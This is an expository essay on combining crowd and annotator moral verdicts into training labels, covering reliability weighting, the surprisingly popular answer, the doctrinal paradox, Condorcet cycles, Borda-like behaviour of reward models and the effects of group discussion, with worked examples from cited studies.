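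On tasks with known answers, the algorithm often beats a majority vote. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) compared the two on four sets of crowdsourced labels. With five labels per item, the algorithm raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.9% on whether one sentence follows from another, and from 89.4% to 92.9% on which of two events came first. Some workers on these two tasks had answered many questions at about the level of chance, and the algorithm can detect such workers. On the other two tasks it made almost no difference. On the sentence task, it did slightly worse than a majority vote when each item had only two labels, presumably because it had too little data.

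Ueda and colleagues also found that the busiest workers on those first two tasks tended to be less accurate. Giving less weight to workers who answer a lot raised the accuracy of a two-label vote on the sentence task from 76.9% to as much as 80.9%. In simulations, however, the same correction made results worse when busy workers were more accurate, and Ueda and colleagues point out that a developer usually needs the correct answers to find out whether they are. Developers of moral datasets would face this problem if they used the correction, which may appeal to them because a small number of workers often supply most of the labels.

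### Seven judges against three

Suppose ten judges label 100 cases as "wrong" or "acceptable". Seven share a prejudice that makes them give the wrong verdict on the same 30 cases, but they are right on the other 70. The other three judges are right on every case.

The majority verdict matches the verdict of the seven judges on all 100 cases, so the algorithm starts by treating their verdicts as correct. For simplicity, we assume it estimates a single accuracy for each judge.

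| Judges | Real accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The seven who share an error | 70% | 100% |
| The three who are always right | 100% | 70% |

The estimates are the exact reverse of the truth, and repeating the steps doesn't correct them. If the software caps estimated accuracy at 99% to avoid infinite weights, the seven now have a combined weight of 32.2 and the three have 2.5, so the 7–3 vote has become roughly 13 to 1. The labels are no worse than the majority's, with 30 wrong in both cases, but the algorithm assigns far more confidence to the errors.

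A better starting guess wouldn't solve the problem. The algorithm treats judges' errors as independent once the correct answer is fixed. Under that assumption, three judges are very unlikely to make the same 30 mistakes, but seven are about 10¹⁰⁶ times less likely to do so. The algorithm therefore attributes the mistakes to the three. A shared prejudice would easily explain the pattern, but the model doesn't allow for that possibility.

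If the seven judges made their mistakes independently, the same method would work well. The first vote, which includes the three accurate judges, would be right about 97% of the time. The algorithm would then identify those three as the best, and the new weights would correct most of the remaining errors. The method is therefore good at finding careless judges, but not a prejudice that most of the panel shares.

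McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, criticise a family of such models for assuming that the consensus is right. Their own model drops this assumption, but they warn that one version of it could make a similar mistake. If a small group were right on every question that the majority got wrong, that version might classify the small group as misinformed.

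Agreement can still be a good guide to a judge's competence when the consensus is mostly correct. McCoy and Prelec tested a consensus model on 220 people who had answered questions about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art prices. Its estimates of each person's competence correlated at 0.74 with their actual accuracy. But McCoy and Prelec could check those estimates only because all the questions had known answers.

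### Pooling the moral scores of language models

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to scores between 0 and 1. They had a language model shorten 42,501 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole". Four language models then scored how acceptable the narrator's behaviour was under each of five standards, including justice, virtue and common sense.

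The method assumes that each dilemma is either acceptable or not under a given standard. It also assumes that each model's scores follow one bell curve for acceptable behaviour and another for unacceptable, both cut off at 0 and 1. It starts with average scores of 0.8 for acceptable behaviour and 0.2 for unacceptable. It then alternates between estimating the probability that each dilemma is acceptable and re-estimating the centre and width of every model's two curves. Models whose curves are narrow and far apart have the most influence.

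The curves also adjust for how each model uses the scale. GPT-4o mini gave an average of 0.66 to behaviour that the group considered acceptable and 0.42 to the rest. Llama 2's averages were closer together, at 0.53 and 0.40. Under the published curves, a neutral-looking score of 0.5 from GPT-4o mini is evidence against the narrator, at odds of about 5 to 3, while the same score from Llama 2 is almost no evidence either way.

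To test the method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake judge that answered 0 or 1 at random. In a plain average, this judge had a large influence because its scores were always extreme, while the real models mostly gave cautious scores near the middle. On all five standards, the averaged verdicts agreed more with the random judge (agreement scores, or F1, of 72 to 81) than with any real model (58 to 75 for the best one on each standard). The new method detected that the random judge's answers were unrelated to the other judges' answers. The random judge's F1 fell to between 42 and 56, and the real models' scores changed by less than 0.1.

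This method protects well against noise, but the plain average of scores it was compared with is easy to beat. If the developer had converted every score to a yes or no and taken a vote, the random judge would have had only one vote in five. The test also didn't include judges with a shared bias, which is the harder problem. If three of the four models had the same prejudice, the method would probably rate them as reliable and the fourth as unreliable.

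Yuan and colleagues aim for "coherence over correctness" because, they argue, such dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers and people facing them look for a reference point. They also compared the pooled verdicts with human labels on 400 samples, using two of the standards. The verdicts matched on 56% of samples when the question was whether the narrator had followed moral rules, and on 61% when it was whether the behaviour did the most good overall. On the cases that people found clearest, the figures rose to 68% and 78%. In one case, a man traded away his nephews' games console for furniture after the boys neglected school. Ten annotators from Asia and ten from Europe judged the case, and both groups found his behaviour acceptable under both standards, but the pooled models rated it unacceptable under both.

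The team also retrained part of Llama 2 to match the group's verdicts on moral rules more closely, which raised its agreement score from 38 to 59. They take such improvements as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. The improvements do suggest that the consensus follows a pattern a model can learn, but a model could also learn a prejudice this way.

### The surprisingly popular answer

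Another way to find a correct minority is to ask people to predict how others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If 65% say "yes" but the average prediction was 75%, the chosen answer is "no", because 35% said "no" and people expected only 25% to.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. To see why the predictions help, suppose everyone knows that 85% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65% would if it weren't, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. People who lean toward yes put the probability that Philadelphia is the capital at 57% and predict that about 76% will say yes. People who lean toward no put it at 30% and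 predict 71%. The average prediction is just under 75%, but only 65% actually say yes, which shows that Philadelphia isn't the capital.

Prelec and colleagues prove that this always works for two options under ideal conditions. People must share the same background knowledge, know how the vote would divide under each possible answer, and reason perfectly from their own evidence. The group must also be very large, and some people must get the answer wrong. The correct answer then always gets a larger share of the vote than it would if it were false. People's predictions of that share fall between the two levels, so on average they are too low. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method using only votes and confidence can guarantee the correct answer, even under these conditions. In the Philadelphia example, both sides were about equally confident.

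Real people did well enough for the method to be useful. Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, with reductions of 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. It also corrected a bias shared by art professionals, who knew that expensive works are rare and tended to guess low. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing a high enough price category, and the majority had only a 10% chance. The method needed only about 25% of the professionals to vote for a high price before accepting it.

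None of the 490 questions was moral. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for claims that nobody can verify, including some in law and public policy, but moral disagreements can break its central assumption. The person who knows about Harrisburg expects to be outnumbered because she knows something that most people don't, whereas a moral dissenter may expect it simply because she knows that her neighbours disagree with her.

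Suppose 35% of people in a town in 1850 condemn slavery, and 35% of people in a town today condemn interracial marriage. In both towns, people predict that only 25% will hold the minority view. Because the numbers are the same, the method sides with the minority in both. If today's common view of both questions is right, the method corrects a terrible mistake in the first town and introduces a prejudice in the second.

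For the method to work on a moral question, more people must call an act wrong if it really is wrong than if it isn't. Verdicts that come entirely from custom don't meet this condition, because people would have learned the same custom either way. The method then detects a mistake about public opinion. In a survey that McCoy and Prelec describe, for example, about half of a group of students were willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". The willing students predicted that 61% of others would agree, and the unwilling ones predicted 30%. The average prediction was therefore about 45%, which makes "yes" the surprisingly popular answer even though the question has no correct answer.

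If the reference standard is what most people think, the majority of a large random sample is already right, so giving reliable judges more weight adds an error whenever it overturns the majority's verdict.

The method is more promising when a moral disagreement depends on a fact. If a few annotators know that a common medicine is dangerous for children, they may condemn a babysitter for giving it and expect most people to be unaware of the danger. When a verdict is surprisingly popular, a developer could ask the dissenters what they know, add that information to the description and collect new labels. She wouldn't have to accept their verdict based on the predictions alone.

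### Experts, steady judges and good test scores

Developers can also use evidence from outside the vote to decide who deserves more weight. A professional title is the simplest such evidence, but it's a doubtful guide to moral competence. The order in which philosophers read the trolley cases influenced their judgments about as much as it influenced those of other academics. Giving experts more weight is easier to defend when their expertise concerns the facts of a case. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, which uses the allocation of donated kidneys as its test case, lists ignorance, confusion and bias among the most common sources of error in moral judgment. A transplant doctor is less likely to be ignorant of what happens to patients who wait for a kidney, but her training doesn't make her an authority on whether a parent should get one before someone without children.

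Factual expertise also varies by subject, so one weight per person may be too crude. The nurse and the housing officer from the earlier example are each right on 90% of cases in her own field and 60% in the other's. They are equally accurate overall, so they get equal weights and tie whenever they disagree. If a coin toss decides the ties, the pair is right 75% of the time. Weights that depend on the field let the nurse decide medical cases and the housing officer decide housing cases, which raises accuracy to 90%.

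A developer could give more weight to people who give the same verdict when they see a case again. Inconsistency does limit how accurate someone can be, since two opposite verdicts on a case can't both be right. But consistent people can still be inaccurate. Someone who answers "wrong" to everything is perfectly consistent, and a bigot can be too. Weighting by consistency would also penalise people for changing their minds after careful thought or for wavering on close calls. It makes more sense to exclude annotators who often reverse their verdicts on easy cases than to weight everyone by consistency.

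Test cases with agreed answers seem fairer, since every annotator takes the same test. But if the test contains only clear cases, such as whether it's wrong to kick a stranger, almost everyone will pass and the developer will learn little beyond who was paying attention. If it contains disputed cases, whoever writes the answer key decides whose judgments get more weight.

Suppose six annotators think it acceptable to stay silent while a stranger makes a harmful mistake, and four think it wrong. The developer gives them a test of 20 cases. All ten agree with the answer key on 14 cases, and the other six cases are about harmful silence. If the key marks such silence as wrong, the four score 100% and the six score 70%. With scores capped at 95%, the four have a combined weight of 11.8 against 5.1, so they win every future vote on the subject. If the key marks silence as acceptable, the six win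 instead, with 17.7 against 3.4. The annotators' views are the same in both cases, so the person who wrote those six test answers has decided the label for every similar case in the dataset, even though the method presents that label as the verdict of the most reliable judges.

Some tests depend less on their author's moral views, such as factual questions about a case or pairs of cases that differ only in a surname. But an annotator could pass them all and still have terrible values. For disputed cases, a developer can ask people who disagree to write separate answer keys and calculate the weighted labels under each one. Where a label changes with the key, the weights only reflect the opinion of whoever wrote the key, and the developer would do better to keep the separate verdicts.

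## Why can majority moral verdicts contradict each other?

A panel's majority verdicts can contradict each other even when every judge is consistent. Suppose a friend asks Ruth to help him move house, and she answers "I'll be there". On the day, her sister falls ill, and Ruth stays with her instead. Three judges consider whether Ruth made a promise, whether such a promise would still bind her once her sister fell ill, and whether she was wrong not to help her friend. All three accept that she was wrong if and only if the first two answers are both yes.

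| | Did she promise? | Would the promise bind her here? | Was breaking it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Judge 2 thinks the illness cancels the promise. Judge 3 thinks Ruth only stated a plan, though a real promise would have bound her. Both positions are consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict each other. By majority vote, Ruth made a promise, it was binding, and breaking it wasn't wrong.

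Legal scholars noticed this problem, the *doctrinal paradox*, in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) gives the standard example. Two of three judges find that a contract was valid and two find that it was breached, but only one finds both and so holds the defendant liable. The contradiction arises because the two majorities do not consist of the same judges.

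Adding judges doesn't prevent these contradictions. If 60% of a large pool accept each of two premises, and accepting one has no connection with accepting the other, only 36% accept both. A large panel will then almost always accept both premises and reject the conclusion. With four premises, this happens even if 80% of the pool accept each one, because only 41% accept all four.

The premises can also mix values with factual beliefs. In *Collective Wisdom*, List describes a simplified version of a debate in the French Constituent Assembly of 1789 about adding a second chamber to parliament. One third of the members wanted to destabilise the regime and thought a second chamber would stabilise it. Another third wanted stability and agreed that a second chamber would bring it. The last third wanted stability but expected a second chamber to have the opposite effect. One majority therefore wanted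 stability and a different majority believed that a second chamber would bring it, but two thirds of the members opposed creating one. The Assembly voted only on the second chamber, so the contradiction never appeared on the record.

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider any procedure that turns the judges' verdicts into group verdicts and meets three conditions:

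- *Universal domain*: it works for every possible combination of verdicts, provided that each judge is consistent and takes a position on every claim.
- *Anonymity*: it treats the judges alike, so the result stays the same if two of them swap all their verdicts.
- *Systematicity*: it treats the claims alike, so the group's verdict on a claim depends only on the judges' verdicts on that claim, by the same rule every time.

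The group's verdicts must also be rational, meaning that the group takes a position on every claim, never accepts both a claim and its negation, and accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted. According to the theorem, no procedure can meet all these conditions for two or more judges if the claims include *P*, *Q*, "*P* and *Q*" and the negation of "*P* and *Q*".

Ruth's case proves it for three judges. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of judges who accept a claim can determine whether the group accepts it. Two judges accept that she promised, two accept that the promise binds, and two deny that both are true. If two votes are enough, the group accepts three claims that can't all be true. If two votes aren't enough, the group rejects all three. But if it rejects the third claim, it must accept that she promised and that the promise binds, and it has rejected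 both of those claims.

Treating judges unequally hardly helps. List reports a later theorem that he proved with Franz Dietrich. If a procedure meets the other conditions and always gives consistent verdicts on suitably connected claims, it either copies one fixed judge or reverses all her verdicts.

### The ways out and what they cost

A developer therefore has to give up one of the conditions, and the choice can decide the label.

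| Procedure | Promised? | Binding? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion | yes | yes | yes |
| Vote on the conclusion only | no verdict | no verdict | no |
| Vote on "promised" and "wrong", derive the rest | yes | no | no |
| Vote on "binding" and "wrong", derive the rest | no | yes | no |
| Require more than two thirds of the votes | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |

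*Premise-based voting* provides reasons along with the verdict, but it can produce a verdict that every judge rejects. In an example by List and Pettit, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker denies a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But every premise has a 2–1 majority, so a vote on the premises approves it. A dataset labelled this way could record an act as wrong although none of its annotators thought so.

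Premise-based voting also gives people a reason to misreport their views. List points out that members who opposed a second chamber could have blocked it by denying a premise they believed.

*Conclusion-based voting* avoids this but discards the judges' reasons. Judges 2 and 3 both find that Ruth did nothing wrong, one because of the illness and the other because of her words. A model trained only on the verdict "acceptable" has no information about which reason should matter in the next case.

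A developer can also set an order of priority, so that earlier decisions limit later ones. In the third and fourth rows of the table, different orders lead to the same conclusion about Ruth's conduct, but for incompatible reasons. List and Pettit see no independent way to tell premises from conclusions. For example, someone who feels sure that Ruth did nothing wrong may reasonably infer that the promise wasn't binding.

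A developer can remove the contradiction by asking judges only about logically unconnected claims, because the theorem applies only to connected ones. But users may still ask the trained model whether Ruth made a promise, even if the developer asked judges only whether she acted wrongly.

Another restriction concerns the judges. Suppose they can line up in a single order so that, for every claim, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. If the number of judges is odd, the majority then agrees with the middle judge on every claim, so its verdicts are consistent if hers are. No such order exists in Ruth's case, and a developer can't count on one in a diverse pool.

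The rule in the last row of the table works because if fewer than a third of the judges reject each of three accepted claims, at least one judge accepts all three, so the claims can't contradict each other. But with five annotators, a claim would need four votes, and many divisive cases would get no label.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that choosing a procedure for combining opinions is itself a moral decision. Ruth's case supports their argument, since the same three opinions can lead to a verdict of guilty or innocent, depending on the procedure.

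### When premises are the better thing to vote on

If the claims have correct answers, we can compare how often each procedure reaches them. Suppose each premise is true in half of all cases, each judge is right about each premise with probability 0.6, and all errors are independent.

| Panel and procedure | Right when the act was wrong | Right when it wasn't | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 judges, premises | 47% | 82% | 73% |
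| 5 judges, conclusion | 25% | 93% | 76% |
| 101 judges, premises | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| 101 judges, conclusion | under 1% | almost 100% | 75% |

A judge recognises a wrong act only if she is right about both premises, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Because this is below one half, Condorcet's theorem implies that adding judges makes a majority vote on the conclusion less likely to condemn a wrong act, and a large panel almost never does. List puts the threshold for two premises at the square root of one half, so judges need a competence above about 0.71 on each premise for a large panel to recognise wrong acts reliably.

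Voting on the conclusion does slightly better overall with five judges because judges can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If Ruth made no promise and the illness would have excused her anyway, a judge who wrongly thinks she promised still reaches the correct verdict. Bovens and Rabinowicz find in *Democracy and Argument* that this advantage is greatest when there are few voters, their competence is low and the conclusion is rarely true. When the judges' competence rises to 0.75, voting on the premises is better even with five judges, at 90% versus 88%.

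Bovens and Rabinowicz also prove that premise-based voting is better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. Whenever most judges are right about both premises, a majority is right about each, but the reverse doesn't hold.

In the table, conclusion-based voting has an advantage with small panels, which are common in moral datasets, because it has a strong tendency to acquit. It misses three quarters of the wrong acts. These figures assume that the annotators don't share a mistaken view of, say, when illness excuses a broken promise.

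### Rankings that go in circles

Annotators can also contradict each other as a group when they compare acts. Suppose three of them rank lying to a friend, breaking a promise and reading someone's diary, from worst to least bad:

- Annotator 1: lie, promise, diary
- Annotator 2: promise, diary, lie
- Annotator 3: diary, lie, promise

By two votes to one, the lie is worse than the broken promise, the broken promise is worse than reading the diary, and reading the diary is worse than the lie. This is a *Condorcet cycle*. If three people ranked three acts at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 5.6%, would produce such a cycle.

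*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle in the majority's preferences approaches certainty as options are added. The proof assumes that rankings come from a random model in which some options tend to rank higher than others. Real moral rankings probably have more structure, since almost everyone considers murder worse than reading someone's diary. The result is therefore not an estimate of how often cycles occur in practice.

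Cycles are a problem for a common way of training chatbots. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Scores can't form a cycle, because if one is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the first must be higher than the third. Liu and colleagues show that a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

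One response is to choose by lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends training methods that follow voting rules of this kind. In the cycle above, a fair lottery would name each act the worst a third of the time. This treats the three acts equally, but someone who asked twice which was worst could get two different answers.

### Why reward models behave like a Borda count

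A reward model can depart from the majority even without a cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied *hidden context*, which is anything that influences people's choices but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as who the annotator is and what she values.

The usual training method assumes that if answers *a* and *b* have scores *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*), a person prefers *a* with probability

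exp(*u*(*a*)) ÷ (exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*)))

Training fits scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate against the others equals its actual average win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by their actual average win rate. A *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it, produces the same ranking. This result assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often.

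Suppose five annotators rank what Ruth could do when her sister falls ill. She could keep the promise (A), stay with her sister and phone her friend (B), or stay without phoning (C). Three annotators rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Option | Wins against the other two | Average | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 6 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 7 |
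| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 2 |

A beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote, but B wins the Borda count. Fitting the formula to these choices gives B a score about 0.31 higher than A's. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do, and a chatbot trained on it would learn to recommend B.

That may be good advice, because everyone ranks B first or second and two people rank A last. But the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%. A developer could therefore reverse the chatbot's moral advice by adding a poor answer to the comparisons. Annotators could manipulate the result too. If the three who favour A falsely ranked B last, A would win with 6 points, against 5 for C and 4 for B.

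Pairwise choices also don't show how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives advice on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about a grant for poor students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which greatly harms the few who need it. They prove that no method can always use such choices to rank options by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

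Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer, which can reveal hidden disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. When the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range, the best version preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The test combined two known criteria, so it doesn't show how well the method handles clashes between people's moral views.

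### What a model learns from contradictory labels

Suppose a developer trains a model on the three majority labels from Ruth's case. Each label has its own term in the training objective, and no term penalises a contradiction. The model can therefore fit all three labels by answering that Ruth promised, that the promise was binding and that breaking it wasn't wrong. Its verdict may then depend on how it reaches it, because reasoning from the first two answers leads to "wrong", while answering directly gives "acceptable".

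Training on the judges' separate verdicts avoids contradictory targets. The model would learn probabilities of 67% for each premise and 33% for the conclusion, which are compatible. The shares from any group of consistent judges are compatible, since they describe how many judges hold each view. The contradiction appears only when each share is rounded to yes or no, as happens in a majority vote or in sampling at a low temperature.

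Sampling doesn't restore consistency, however. If a user asked the three questions in separate conversations, and the model sampled each answer with these probabilities, the answers would contradict each other about 48% of the time. No judge in this example contradicts herself. To be as consistent as the judges, a model would have to learn which verdicts individual judges hold together.

None of these works measured how often majority labels contradict each other in real moral data. A dataset that records only final verdicts can't reveal the doctrinal paradox, because it contains no votes on the premises.

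### Combining reasons from Reddit

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, tried to combine people's reasons instead of their verdicts. They chose 600 especially divisive posts from "Am I the Asshole", each with at least 50 comments. They used the language model GPT-5.1 to record whether each comment attributed harm, intent, empathy or an apology to the person who wrote the post, and to rate the quality of the comment's reasoning from 1 to 5 on five measures.

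These ratings determine the comment's weight. For harm and intent, it is

(justification + deliberation) × lack of bias

For empathy and apology, ratings for ethical principle and fairness replace the two in brackets. Weights range from 2 to 50, so one comment with a weight of 50 can outweigh nine with a weight of 5. The program Z3 then looks for the set of four yes-or-no answers that conflicts with the least total comment weight.

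A fixed table turns these answers into a verdict. If there was no harm, the poster is not at fault. If the harm was intentional, the poster is at fault. If the harm was accidental, nobody is at fault when the poster showed empathy or apologised, and everyone is at fault otherwise.

Each constraint from a comment concerns only one of the four answers, so the program is equivalent to taking a separate weighted vote on each premise and then looking up the conclusion in the table. Munir and colleagues describe this as logical reasoning across conflicting testimony, but it is premise-based voting with reliability weights. The verdict always fits the table but may still be morally wrong.

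The method changed Reddit's verdict on 372 of the 600 posts (62%), most often from "not at fault" to "at fault". In one post, the narrator called someone a creep and slammed a door. Popular comments excused this as a reaction to intrusive behaviour, but several highly rated ones pointed out that the person was autistic, and the verdict changed.

The 62% doesn't measure how often majority verdicts are inconsistent, because the researchers deliberately chose divisive posts and took the "majority" label from the highest-scoring comment, whose verdict may not have been the most common. Munir and colleagues suggest that the shift occurs because better reasoning reveals a stricter moral truth. The table could also explain it, since under its rules the poster is at fault for any intentional harm, whatever the reason, unless GPT-5.1 has already counted the harm as justified and recorded none.

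Human checks offer limited support for this method. Reviewers accepted GPT-5.1's reading of 81% of 400 comments. On 50 posts, reviewers who hadn't seen Reddit's label or Z3's four yes-or-no answers agreed with the new verdicts 86% of the time. Munir and colleagues don't report how often these reviewers agreed with Reddit's verdicts on the same posts, so the 86% isn't evidence that the new verdicts were better. They acknowledge that their reviewers were few and similar to one another, and that the four premises leave out consent, power and past relationships. Because one language model rates every argument, its biases also strongly influence whose reasons count.

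A more informative test would apply three methods to the same comments: counting their verdicts, voting on the four premises with equal weights, and voting on the premises with the quality weights. Comparing the last two methods would isolate the effect of the weights. If the researchers included only commenters whose own verdicts followed the table, comparing the first two would show how often the doctrinal paradox occurs in these disputes.

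## Does discussion before voting help?

Munir and colleagues combined reasons from Reddit commenters, who could read one another's comments before writing their own. If annotators work alone, one who knows that the neighbour works nights can't tell the others. But if annotators talk, one confident speaker with a false belief can mislead them all.

### Less bias, fewer independent judges

Suppose 20 annotators rate how bad an act is. All of them are too lenient by 0.5, partly because few know a relevant fact, and the rest of each person's error is independent with a variance of 1. Discussion spreads the fact and reduces the shared error to 0.3. It also makes people who have talked together err alike, with a correlation of 0.4. The earlier formula for the effective number of judges then gives these results:

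| Design | Effective number of judges | Squared bias | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 rate alone | 20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| All 20 discuss the case together, then rate | 2.3 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Four separate groups of five discuss it, then rate | 7.7 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

One large discussion makes the average rating less accurate, even though it makes every annotator less biased. Four small discussions make the average more accurate because one group's errors can offset another's. The result is also more accurate than the average of a thousand people rating alone, whose expected squared error would be 0.251. But if discussion left the bias at 0.5, the four groups' expected squared error would be 0.38, which is worse than that of 20 people working alone. To match those 20 people, the groups would have to reduce the bias to about 0.41.

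Condorcet's original theorem assumes that judges err independently, and people who have talked to each other no longer do, so discussion seems risky. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this is less of a problem once we hold fixed everything that influences all the judges. What the judges learn from the discussion is then one more shared influence, and if they vote in secret, they still don't affect one another's votes. Ideally, discussion also makes each judge more competent.

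Discussion before voting can make the majority more accurate or less accurate. In the earlier case of the babysitter who gives a child a common medicine, suppose each annotator has only a 0.3 probability of being right because few know the medicine is dangerous. The majority of five is then right 16% of the time. If someone explains the danger and that probability rises to 0.8, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if most annotators already knew of the danger and a persuasive speaker convinced them the medicine was safe, the majority's accuracy could fall from 94% to 16%.

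The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as sharing sources. Each person then draws on more sources, and the differences between people shrink. Groups whose members already know the same things and reason in the same way therefore gain little from talking.

### Seeing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested a mild form of influence, in which people saw others' answers but couldn't discuss them. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and paid them for accurate answers to six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw either the group's average, everyone's answers, or nothing new.

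When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The correct answer also ended up further from the middle of the group's range, and the students became more confident. A developer who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

The individual students did improve, though. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

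collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. If the truth is 10 and two people guess 4 and 12, their average is 8, so the collective error is 4. The average individual error is 20 and the diversity is 16. If they then move to 7 and 9, the collective error is still 4, but the average individual error drops to 5.

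When diversity falls and collective error doesn't change, the typical person must have moved closer to the truth. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* found that the median individual error in an online guessing game fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after players saw others' answers, and to 9.8 after another round. Seeing others' answers can therefore narrow the accuracy gap between the typical labeler and the pooled answer by making the labeler more accurate, without improving the pooled answer.

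These results don't settle whether influence helps crowds in general. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of influence depends on the combination of how much a few people dominate the network and what people believed at the start.

### Four groups against 1,400 people

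Actual discussion did much better in an experiment that Navajas, Niella and colleagues reported in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017). At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people privately answered eight factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Afterwards, everyone answered all eight again in private.

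The main analysis used the 1,400 people in the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial answers. Since averaging 1,400 answers removes nearly all individual error, most of the remaining error was probably shared, and discussion seems to have reduced it. The groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their members' initial answers, although the statistical evidence for this was modest.

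A second chance to think doesn't explain the result, because averaging people's second answers to questions their groups hadn't discussed reduced the error by less than 3%. Navajas and colleagues also tried seven simple rules for combining the members' first answers, such as taking the median or following the most confident person, but the groups' answers were more accurate than those from any of the rules. When the experiment was repeated in a laboratory with 100 students, participants mostly reported sharing arguments and reasoning together.

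Discussion made answers more alike within groups but more different between groups. Choosing people from different groups therefore reduced the error by 26% on average, compared with choosing the same number from fewer groups. These results come from only four discussed questions, all with answers that someone could look up. For example, a member who remembered the height of a similar tower could give the others a useful reason to change their minds.

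### When groups discuss moral questions

Some of the same researchers later ran a similar experiment on moral questions. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues asked 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver to rate from 0 to 10 how acceptable certain acts were. In one case, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby to save the rest of the family. In another, researchers delete an AI program that has asked them not to. Groups of three discussed each case for up to two minutes and wrote down a shared rating if they could agree on one. The people in Buenos Aires then rated the cases again in private.

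The study measured agreement and changes of opinion. It had no standard for deciding which ratings were correct, so it can't show whether discussion made people's moral judgments more accurate.

About 73% of the Buenos Aires debates ended in agreement, judging by the sample sizes in the analysis. Groups agreed more often when the member with the middle rating was confident and those with extreme ratings were not. The middle member also had the most influence on the shared rating. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, but a group that follows its middle member settles near 9. If the correct rating is 0, meaning completely unacceptable, only the first person was right and the discussion has moved the group further from that answer.

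Average opinion became more extreme in 41.1% of debates and more moderate in 42.5%. Confidence rose even in groups that failed to agree. Thousands of people reached agreement in their small groups, but the whole crowd came no closer to a single view. Across all participants, the average rating of each case moved by at most 0.7 points, and in three of the four cases the ratings were slightly more spread out afterwards.

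Longer discussion with more information doesn't necessarily produce agreement. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* describes 15 New Zealanders who heard experts from both sides over four days. Their views became firmer and more divided, with some moving to strong support and others to strong opposition. If they disagreed about values, this may have been a good outcome, since each juror could have reached a better-informed version of her own view. A developer who required a unanimous label would have hidden their division.

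### Forum votes that everyone can see

People who judge posts on "Am I the Asshole" could often see what others had already written and upvoted, so developers who use their verdicts as labels may be measuring early popularity as well as moral opinion. Lorenz and colleagues cite an experiment with an online music market in which almost any song of average quality could become a hit once listeners saw how often others had downloaded it.

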